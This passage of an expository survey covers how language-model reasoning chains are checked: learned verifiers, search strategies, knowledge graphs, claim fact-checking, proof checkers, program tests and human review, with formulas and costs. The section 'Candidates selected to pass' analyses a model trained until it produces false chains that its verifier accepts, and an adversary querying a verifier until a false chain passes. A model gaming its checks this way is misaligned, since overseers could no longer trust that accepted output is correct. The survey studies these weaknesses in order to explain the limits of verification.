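Where no reliable verifier exists, developers can train one on chains that experts have labelled. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask how many examples this takes. Suppose that the right verifier is one of *M* possible ones, and that each example is a random chain with its first false step marked. A verifier that errs on more than a fraction ε of chains agrees with *n* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*n*. The chance that any such verifier agrees with all of them is at most *M* times this, so it is below δ after

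(ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With a million possible verifiers, 1,842 examples are enough to be 99% sure that any verifier that agrees with all of them errs on at most 1% of chains.

This guarantee covers only new chains from the same source as the examples. Balcan and colleagues warn that such a verifier is "not secure against adaptive use". When it rejects a step, the model will keep trying others until the whole chain passes. The final chain is the result of many queries and may be unlike anything in the training data, so the 1% error rate is not guaranteed for it.

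They therefore define a stricter, "trustable" verifier, which on most problems must reject every false chain, whatever its source. If each problem has only a few true chains and the training data include all of them, the same formula gives the number of examples needed, with problems in place of chains. At every point on a true chain, the method labels each wrong next step as false. Every false chain departs from the true ones at some step, and the training examples cover all such departures for the problems they include. The method requires a finite set of possible steps, and the verifier will reject a valid chain that the reference solutions do not contain.

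When a problem has many true chains and the training data contain one random example for each problem, learning can require far more examples. For instance, chains might fall into a million groups, with only one group false, and each of a million possible verifiers might reject a different group. A true example shows only that its own group is true. Any method that accepts at least half of the true chains and no false ones then needs on the order of a million examples.

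More structure can make a verifier easy to learn again. If a chain is valid whenever it uses only permitted axioms, and each of 20 axioms may or may not be permitted, there are about a million possible verifiers. But the verifier can accept only the axioms that appear in true examples, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of possible verifiers.

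### Learning while the generator reacts

Another approach is to train the verifier during the search. In *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), the verifier judges chains one at a time, and after each one an expert reveals the first false step, if there is one. The chains may come in any order and may depend on the verifier's earlier answers, so the guarantee limits the total number of mistakes instead of the average error rate.

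If all mistakes count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the possible verifiers that have not yet been wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with a million possible verifiers, it makes at most 19 mistakes. Ruling out false acceptances can cause a huge number of false rejections, but allowing even one false acceptance greatly reduces that number. The paper's general bound gives the following upper limits for a million possible verifiers.

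| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

For some problems the drop is even steeper. If exactly one of a million chains is false and nobody knows which, a verifier that must never accept it may wrongly reject the 999,999 others first. But if the verifier is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept every chain until the expert identifies the false one, and so make only one mistake.

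*Verify to Amplify* also shows how to build a reliable system from an unreliable generator. At each step, the generator makes proposals until the verifier accepts one. If none passes within a set number of attempts, the system answers "I don't know". Here a step is correct only if it is valid and does not lead into a dead end. Suppose that on most problems, whenever the chain so far is correct, the generator has at least a 10% chance of proposing a correct next step. On those problems, with a perfect verifier and 77 attempts per step, the system has at most a 1% chance of running out of attempts during a 20-step chain.

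With a learned verifier, the share of wrong answers depends only on false acceptances, while false rejections increase the share of "I don't know" answers. The theorem divides a chosen total error between the two in proportion to the limits on each kind of mistake. If training allows at most one false acceptance and 99 false rejections, and the chosen total error is 10%, then at most 0.1% of problems end in a wrong answer, and false rejections increase the share of "I don't know" answers by at most 9.9 percentage points. These results are theoretical and assume that one of the possible verifiers is perfect.

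The verifier also has to train on the situations that its own mistakes create. Suppose a generator normally behaves well, but often proposes one particular false step after the verifier has rejected a true one. A perfect verifier never rejects a true step, so records of its conversations with the generator never show this behaviour. A verifier trained on those records will sometimes reject a true step and then be unprepared for the false one that often follows. The paper proves that training on such records can produce more wrong answers than interactive training, by a factor that grows with the complexity of the set of possible verifiers.

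### Choosing the highest score

A search can also generate a fixed number of candidates and choose the one the verifier scores highest. This is riskier than stopping at the first one that passes. As an illustration, suppose 12.2% of candidates are true, as for 20 steps at *r* = 0.9. One in a thousand is false but gets an even higher score than the true ones, and the rest are false and get low scores. The chance of choosing a true chain is then:

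| Candidates generated | Highest-scoring one is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 40 | 96% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Generating more candidates, up to about 40, raises the chance that at least one is true. Beyond that, it mainly raises the chance of including a misleading chain. A search that stopped at the first high-scoring candidate would be right 99% of the time, because true chains are 122 times as common as misleading ones.

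Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, cite evidence that widening a search can lower accuracy when it keeps the partial chains with the highest noisy scores. Their method relies less heavily on the scores. For each proposed step, one trained model estimates the probability that the step is correct, and another estimates the probability that the chain can still reach the right answer. The method accepts the step with a probability equal to the product of the two estimates, or to a power of that product to give the verifiers more influence. After five rejections, it picks one of the five proposals at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds several chains this way and takes a vote on their final answers.

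Across five reasoning benchmarks, this method had higher average accuracy than the methods it was compared with. The generators were small, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. In about 46% of steps, the method rejected all five proposals, even at the setting that gave the verifiers the least influence, so many steps in the output had first been rejected. The method improves weak models' answers but does not certify those answers.

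### Candidates selected to pass

The most difficult case for a fallible verifier is a generator that has learned to pass it. Suppose developers train a model on its own accepted chains until everything it writes passes. The verifier gives each chain one verdict, which is the same every time, and at first accepts 5% of false chains. At *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20, 73% of the accepted chains are true, and in the simplest case the trained model reproduces this mixture. The other 27% of its output is false, and the verifier accepts all of it. The false acceptance rate has risen from 5% to 100% although the verifier has not changed, and running it again on the new output would not expose the errors.

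Training gives a false chain that passes the verifier the same reward as a true one. If convincing false chains are easier to write than true ones, the model may also learn to produce more of them.

An adversary needs only one false chain that passes. If a verifier accepts 5% of false chains, an adversary trying them at random needs 20 attempts on average to get one accepted. Even a false acceptance rate of one in a million gives little protection against a program that can query the verifier millions of times. Limiting the number of attempts helps if every false chain has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing and the verifier's errors are independently random on each attempt. An adversary making 1,000 attempts then succeeds with probability at most 0.1%, however cleverly it chooses them. A test on ordinary mistakes cannot establish that limit for every chain, because a verifier with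 a low average false acceptance rate may still always accept a few false chains, and an adversary that has found one of them needs only one attempt.

The guarantees for learned verifiers differ in how much selection they allow. The formula that gave 1,842 examples allows none. The guarantee for trustable verifiers holds however the chain is chosen, but usually only on most problems, so an adversary who can also choose the problem may find one of the exceptions. One method in the 2025 paper by Balcan and colleagues prevents this by accepting a chain only if every possible verifier consistent with the examples accepts it. As long as the correct verifier is among them, the method never accepts a false chain on any problem, though it may need a very large number of examples to accept most true ones.

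The limits on total mistakes in *Verify to Amplify* hold even if an adversary chooses every chain, but an expert has to keep correcting the verifier. Once training ends and the verifier is fixed, the guarantee for the whole system covers only the generators the verifier was trained with. These generators may react to the verifier's answers while working on a problem, but they must start afresh on the next one. If developers then train the generator to get more chains accepted, the guarantee no longer applies.

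## How does the estimate apply to checking real language-model outputs?

Real verifiers differ in how much of a chain one query covers and how long the query takes. A database look-up covers one step and takes milliseconds. A proof checker accepts or rejects a whole proof, and a human reviewer can spend an hour and a half on one paper. These differences determine which formula applies and what *c*, *r* and the price of a query stand for.

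### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as "Nebraska – state flower – goldenrod". It is the closest practical match to the graph model of Blum and colleagues. The chain length *c* is the number of triples in a path, *r* is the probability that a suggested triple is true, and a query is a look-up.

In *CREATE*, Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) had models write such paths from memory. One task was to connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with any member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether each triple was true. The paper's averages allow a rough test of *r^c*, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

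| Model | Triples per path | Triples judged true | Predicted share of true paths (*r^c*) | Paths judged entirely true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 2.9 | 77% | 47% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 3.0 | 77% | 46% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 76% | 29% | 41% |

More paths pass than the formula predicts, as in the web-service tasks of Wan and colleagues. This would happen if mistakes cluster in the same paths, or if paths vary in length, because short paths pass more often than the average length suggests.

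The models' true reliability is probably higher than 77%. When one of the researchers labelled 346 triples by hand, the judge had accepted 6% of the false ones and rejected 23% of the true ones. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept only 46% of three-step paths in which every triple is true. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore the judge's mistakes, and the table is better evidence of how often the judge accepts paths than of how often they are true.

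The paths also share many steps. GPT-5 connected Abdul-Jabbar with the academy by 19 paths. Thirteen begin with his studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other six with his Presidential Medal of Freedom, so two queries are enough to check all 19 first steps. Only 42 of the paths' 59 steps are different, so keeping a list of earlier answers would avoid more than a quarter of the queries needed to check everything.

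### Following a proposed path

Besides answering yes or no, a knowledge graph can take an entity and a relation named by the model and return whatever is at the other end. For the Pushkin question, the model could propose "age at death, then the state with that number, then its flower", and the graph would supply 37, Nebraska and the goldenrod. The model never has to state an age, so it could not introduce the mistaken 38. Such a request is more useful than either query in the graph model because it specifies which fact is wanted without requiring the model to guess it. For these requests, *r* becomes the probability that the proposed relation exists in the graph and is the right one to follow.

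Mavromatis, Adeshina and colleagues (2025), in *BYOKG-RAG*, built a system at Amazon that works this way:

1. A language model reads the question and a list of the graph's relation types. It writes down the entities in the question, some relation paths, a database query and a draft answer.
2. The system matches the entities with entries in the graph.
3. It follows each proposed path from those entries and keeps the ones that lead somewhere. It also finds the shortest paths from the question's entities to the draft answer, runs the database query, and retrieves other facts that seem relevant.
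4. The model sees the results and can revise its proposals for a second round.
5. The model answers the question from everything the system has retrieved.

One question asked in which years Stan Kasten's organisation won the World Series. The first round established that he had a leadership role at the Los Angeles Dodgers, and the second retrieved the team's championships. The model did not need to have memorised either fact.

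Mavromatis and colleagues tested the system on two standard sets of questions about Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge graph. WebQSP contains questions from web searches that take one or two steps, and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) contains harder ones that take up to four. The system gave at least one correct answer to 87.1% of WebQSP questions, with an average of 4.5 model calls, and to 71.1% of CWQ questions, with an average of 6.3. A competing system reached 71.4% on CWQ with 15.2 calls. These counts leave out look-ups, which is reasonable when a look-up takes so little time, but it means that the number of verifier queries is a poor measure of how much computation these systems use.

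The system resembles generate-then-verify only up to the last stage. A model that has read the retrieved facts gives the final answer, which need not be the end of a path confirmed in the graph. *Paths-over-Graph* (2024) describes a case closer to the original procedure, in which the model sometimes predicts an answer from its own knowledge and then uses the graph to verify it.

*KG-TRACES* (2025) tested the three most probable relation paths that a trained model proposed for each question. The graph contained none of the three for 11.5% of WebQSP questions and 32.7% of CWQ questions. If the proposals were independent and all questions equally hard, each path would exist 51% of the time on WebQSP and 31% of the time on CWQ, and finding one that exists would take an average of about two attempts on WebQSP and three on CWQ. Neither condition is likely to hold, so some questions would need many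 more attempts.

### Generating only paths that exist

Another way to avoid rejected paths is to prevent the model from generating them. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* because an earlier system, RoG, still made things up despite having access to a graph. RoG, introduced in *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), has a model plan relation paths, retrieves matching paths from the graph and then has the model reason over them. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes "33% hallucination errors" to RoG. This figure comes from a breakdown of reasoning errors and is not an error rate per step, so it does not give 1 − *r*.

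Their own system first collects every path of up to two steps from the entities in the question. It writes these paths as text and stores them in a prefix tree, an index that shows which text can follow any beginning. As the model writes a path, it can choose only continuations in the index. It produces ten paths this way, each with a possible answer, and a second, more general model reads all ten and gives the final answer.

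Every path the model writes is therefore in the graph. On WebQSP, 92.6% of questions received at least one correct answer, compared with 90.7% for the best earlier system. On CWQ, the best version reached 75.8%, compared with 69.5%. Removing the index left the share of correct answers on CWQ almost unchanged, but only 48.1% of the correct answers then came with a path that exists in the graph. In one example, a model without the index wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he came from Mobile, Alabama. Someone who checked only the final answers would have missed this error and the others like it.

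The index takes little time to build. At two steps, it took about 0.28 seconds per question, mostly to split the text into tokens and build the tree. The search for paths took 13 milliseconds, and the index occupied half a megabyte. At three steps, the search took 22 milliseconds and the index occupied 2.5 megabytes.

However, the index also grows exponentially with the length of the chain, because it replaces the factor 1/*r^c* with the number of edges per entity raised to the power *c*. If every entity has ten edges, there are 100 paths of two steps, 100,000 of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. Generate-then-verify needs an average of only 2.9 candidates for ten steps at *r* = 0.9, because the prior narrows the search. Luo and colleagues suggest splitting complex questions into shorter parts, each with its own small index, which reduces the work for the same reason that checking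 step by step does.

The index also does not show which existing path is right, and picking that path was nearly all of the difficulty on WebQSP questions. With an untrained Llama-3.1-8B writing the paths, the system found a correct answer to only 28% of the questions, although every path it wrote was in the graph. After about 14 and a half hours of training on two GPUs, the same model reached 93%.

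### Existing paths that answer another question

In one failure that Luo and colleagues describe, the model was asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented. It wrote a path from Bligh to a government position she had held, and from there to Queensland, where she held it. The correct answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane. Checking the edges cannot reveal the mistake because the path does exist, as with the route through Nebraska to the columbine.

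Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, measured how often answers that pass a check are right. For each question, their system chooses a relation path by a vote among similar training questions whose paths are known. For "who did Vladimir Lenin marry?", the winning path leads from Lenin to a marriage record and then to Nadezhda Krupskaya. The check passes if the path leads to an answer in the graph. On questions set aside in advance, 81.5% of the answers that passed were right on WebQSP and 62.1% on CWQ.

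On the WebQSP test questions, 87.0% of passing answers were right when the path had one relation, and 60.7% were right when it had two. The second figure is lower than the 75.7% expected if each relation had an independent 87.0% chance of being the intended one. A path can therefore misinterpret the question even when the graph confirms every edge, and this can happen more often as paths get longer.

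Jwa and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which accepts an answer only if the path exists and leads to exactly one entity. Among the questions set aside, 89.8% of accepted answers on WebQSP and 95.9% on CWQ were right. But the rule accepted an answer to only 17.6% of the WebQSP questions and 4.9% of the CWQ questions, so the system would have to abstain on the rest or use another method.

The graph itself can be wrong or incomplete. Replacing a fact needed for a WebQSP question with a false one led to an undetected wrong answer in 43.1% of cases. A second check looks for contradictions between facts, but it can judge a fact by other paths only if another path connects the same two entities. That was true of 2.5% of the facts between named entities in the small sets of facts selected for WebQSP and CWQ. The procedure may also reject a correct answer because nobody has recorded a fact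 it depends on. The graph extracts contained no correct answer for 19% of CWQ test questions, so the procedure would fail on those questions no matter how many candidates it tried.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the path to it was suitable either. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right path goes from a person to a sibling and then to the sibling's nationality. Because the two have the same nationality, a path directly to the person's own nationality reaches the same answer. Developers who label every path to the right answer as correct would teach a learned verifier to accept this shortcut, which fails when siblings have different nationalities.

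### Claims in ordinary text

Most text from language models is not written as triples, so software first has to extract claims that it can check. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several systems that do this. SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, searches the web for each and has a model judge whether the results support it. VeriScore extracts only the claims that a search could verify. FaStFact extracts claims from larger pieces of text and saves queries by relying on the prior, settling some claims without a search when the model is confident.

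Here, one query checks one claim and may involve several searches. The reliability *r* is the share of claims that are true, and *c* is the number of claims that depend on one another. Many answers contain a list of separate claims rather than a chain. If a biography has 20 separate facts and the verifier rejects two, a writer can delete them and keep the other 18. Checking the biography takes exactly 20 queries, whatever *r* is, because a rejected fact never forces a restart. The number of queries grows exponentially only when later claims depend on earlier ones.

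Existing systems mostly treat an answer as a list of separate yes-or-no facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticises this approach because it cannot capture how the facts are ordered and grouped. In the Pushkin chain, such a system would reject the false age but approve both statements about Colorado, giving a score of two out of three even though the answer is wrong.

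Model outputs can contain few checkable claims. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) examined 20,000 explanations that models gave for their judgements about peer reviews. These contained 107,645 observations but only 8,448 candidate claims about the outside world, or 0.42 per explanation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon checked 5,477 of the claims with web search. It could assess 5,414 and found support for 95.9% of those. If claims were independent and *r* = 0.959, a chain of five would be entirely true 81% of the time, and a chain of 20 would be entirely true 43% of the time. This estimate of *r* may be somewhat high, because Argon had also written some of the explanations and could make the same mistakes when checking them.

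Judgements like these can accept false claims and reject true ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared VeriScore with two people who labelled 300 claims. On the claims where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If 3% of accepted claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a chain of 20 accepted claims is entirely true only 54% of the time.

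Calculating the false acceptance rate *f* from these percentages also requires knowing what share of claims the system accepts. If it accepts half of all claims, it accepts 4% of false claims and rejects 27% of true ones. If it accepts 90%, it accepts 29% of false claims and rejects 4% of true ones. The formulas for faulty verifiers need *f*, so one cannot apply them to a study that reports only how often accepted claims are right.

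People do not always agree with each other either. The two annotators in that study gave the same label to 78% of claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two students agreed on 73.0% of 200 claims, while labels from a small model, GPT-5-nano, matched one student's on 76.5% and the other's on 77.0%. By this measure the model is about as good as one student, but the result reflects how hard the labels are to settle more than whether the model is right. Agreement can be much higher when people look at the same evidence. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two additional annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passages behind the original labels, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of the claims.

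### What a claim costs to check

The price of checking one claim varies by a factor of more than a thousand. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that grading 998 short answers against written evidence cost $3.36 in model calls, including two runs of the grader, or about a third of a cent per answer. One answer gave a gale as force 9 on the Beaufort scale. The correct number is 8, and force 9 is a strong gale, but the grader accepted the answer in both runs, so repeating the check did not catch the error.

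Specialised claims need more expensive checks. *DeepFact* (2026) tested several systems on claims in long research reports. The best traditional pipeline was right 58.5% of the time. An existing research agent, GPT-Researcher, reached 69.1% at $0.18 per claim. Searching more deeply raised its cost to $0.28 without improving accuracy. A new agent that looked for evidence on the technical details reached 83.4%, and checking related claims together reduced its cost with little loss of accuracy.

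Human checking cost about $7.50 per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Three annotators labelled each claim from scratch, and two others settled the difficult cases. The following table combines these prices with the formulas for *r* = 0.9, assuming every verdict is correct.

| Verifier | Price per claim | 5 steps, whole candidates | 20 steps, whole candidates | 20 steps, step by step |
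|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with written evidence | $0.0034 | $0.02 | $0.24 | $0.07 |
| Research agent | $0.18 | $1.25 | $13 | $4 |
| Human annotators | $7.50 | $52 | $542 | $167 |

Under the earlier break-even rule, human checking of the five-step chain is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than $127. The threshold for the research agent is about $3, but that is too low, because an agent that is right 69% of the time would let some false chains through. It would often be better to combine the two and have the annotators check only the chains that have passed a cheaper check.

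### Proofs

A proof checker such as Lean checks a whole proof at once. If each of the *c* steps is valid with probability *r*, finding a valid proof takes 1/*r^c* checks on average, without the factor *c*. At *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20, this is 8.2 checks, compared with 72 queries for a verifier that checks one step at a time. The proof checker still goes through every step, so the proof's length affects the computing time, but the steps don't need separate queries.

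A checker that also reports where a proof first fails can reduce the number of checks much further. The model can keep everything before the error and rewrite only the rest. Each step then fails (1 − *r*)/*r* times on average before a valid version appears, and every failure uses one check. Adding the final successful check gives an average of

1 + *c*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

This formula is derived here from the same assumptions as before, including that no valid step leads into a dead end.

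| Step reliability (*r*) | Proof length (*c*) | Checks, starting again after an error | Checks, keeping the part before the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 23,000 | 11 |

For the 1,000-step proof, even step-by-step checking takes 1,010 queries. A checker that can check any number of steps in one query and find the first error needs about one query per mistake.

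About 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with checkable proof code, according to Xena. A proof checker is closer to error-free than the other verifiers, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, as with the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture.

A human expert has to compare the two statements, but one comparison is enough for all the proofs the model tries if the expert approves the formal statement before the search begins. If the model writes a new statement with every attempt, the expert may have to read several, and a proof of the wrong statement wastes the whole search that produced it. For the papers without code, readers have to check the argument itself.

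### Programs

Tests also check a program as a whole. Here *c* is the number of parts that must work together, *r* is the reliability of each part, and one query is one run of the tests. If the model writes a new program after each failure, the average number of runs is again 1/*r^c*. The ADAP experiments on programming problems used this kind of check. If each part has its own tests, a developer can fix the parts separately, and the number of runs is closer to that of checking step by step.

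Passing a set of tests is much weaker evidence that a program is correct than a checked proof, because the tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it passes every test from that period, but it is wrong about 2100. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen tests miss it 37% of the time, and it takes 299 tests to reduce this to 5%. Running the same tests again adds little, since the program will usually pass them again.

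As with other fallible verifiers, searching until a program passes the tests makes it more likely that the accepted program is wrong. Tests can also leave out requirements such as security or speed, and incorrect tests can reject a correct program.

Running a program is not always cheap. *FactReview* (2026) presents a system that checks claims in research papers, partly by running the code behind them. It reports an average cost of $3.20 per paper for model calls, and an average total cost of $14.40 for papers with a completed experiment.

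### Human review

For research papers without formal proofs or runnable code, the verifier is usually a person who reads the whole text. *FactReview* measured how long this takes by having ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience review 36 papers in their research areas. Without help, they took an average of 95.6 minutes per paper and found 5.6 of the known issues. With a report that *FactReview*'s system had prepared in advance, different participants took 24.8 minutes and found 9.4. With a report from the coding tool Codex, they took 33.7 minutes and found 7.1.

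If each review judges a whole chain, certifying an answer takes 1/*r^c* reviews on average. At *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20, that would take about 13 hours of unaided reading, or 3.4 hours with the system's reports. The true figures might be lower, because a reviewer can stop at the first serious error.

The number of issues the reviewers missed is more worrying than the time involved. The papers contained at least 9.4 known issues on average, so reviewers without help missed at least 40% of them. If a reviewer missed each false step in a chain with probability 0.4 and never rejected a true one, a 20-step chain that passed at *r* = 0.9 would be true only 42% of the time. However, many problems in a paper are less clear-cut than a false step, and the students were less experienced than many reviewers.

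Prepared reports save time partly because they direct the reviewer to possible errors, as the opponent does in the debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But a reviewer who relies on a report may overlook whatever it leaves out. The participants accepted 84.6% of the system's judgements on findings that the human reports had not mentioned, and were not convinced by the rest.

### The checks side by side

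The table shows how the estimate changes with the kind of check. The query counts assume that errors are independent, and the prices come from the studies above.

| Kind of check | What one query covers | What *c* counts | Average queries | Price of a query | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph look-up | One triple | Triples in the path | *c*/*r* step by step | Milliseconds | Whether the graph is right and the path fits the question |
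| Index of existing paths | All short paths from an entity | Relations in the path | None after the index is built | 0.28 seconds per question at two steps | The same as for a look-up |
| Web search | One claim | Claims that depend on one another | *c*/*r* step by step, or one per claim for a list | A third of a cent to $0.28 | Errors by the judge or its sources, and how the claims fit together |
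| Proof checker | A whole proof | Steps of the proof | 1/*r^c*, or 1 + *c*(1 − *r*)/*r* if it locates errors | Computing time | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Program tests | A whole program on chosen inputs | Parts that must work together | 1/*r^c* | Computing time | All other inputs, and requirements without tests |
| Human check of a claim | One claim | Claims that depend on one another | *c*/*r* step by step | $7.50 | Claims on which people disagree |
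| Human review | A whole paper | Steps of the argument | 1/*r^c* | 25 to 96 minutes | Errors that the reviewer missed |
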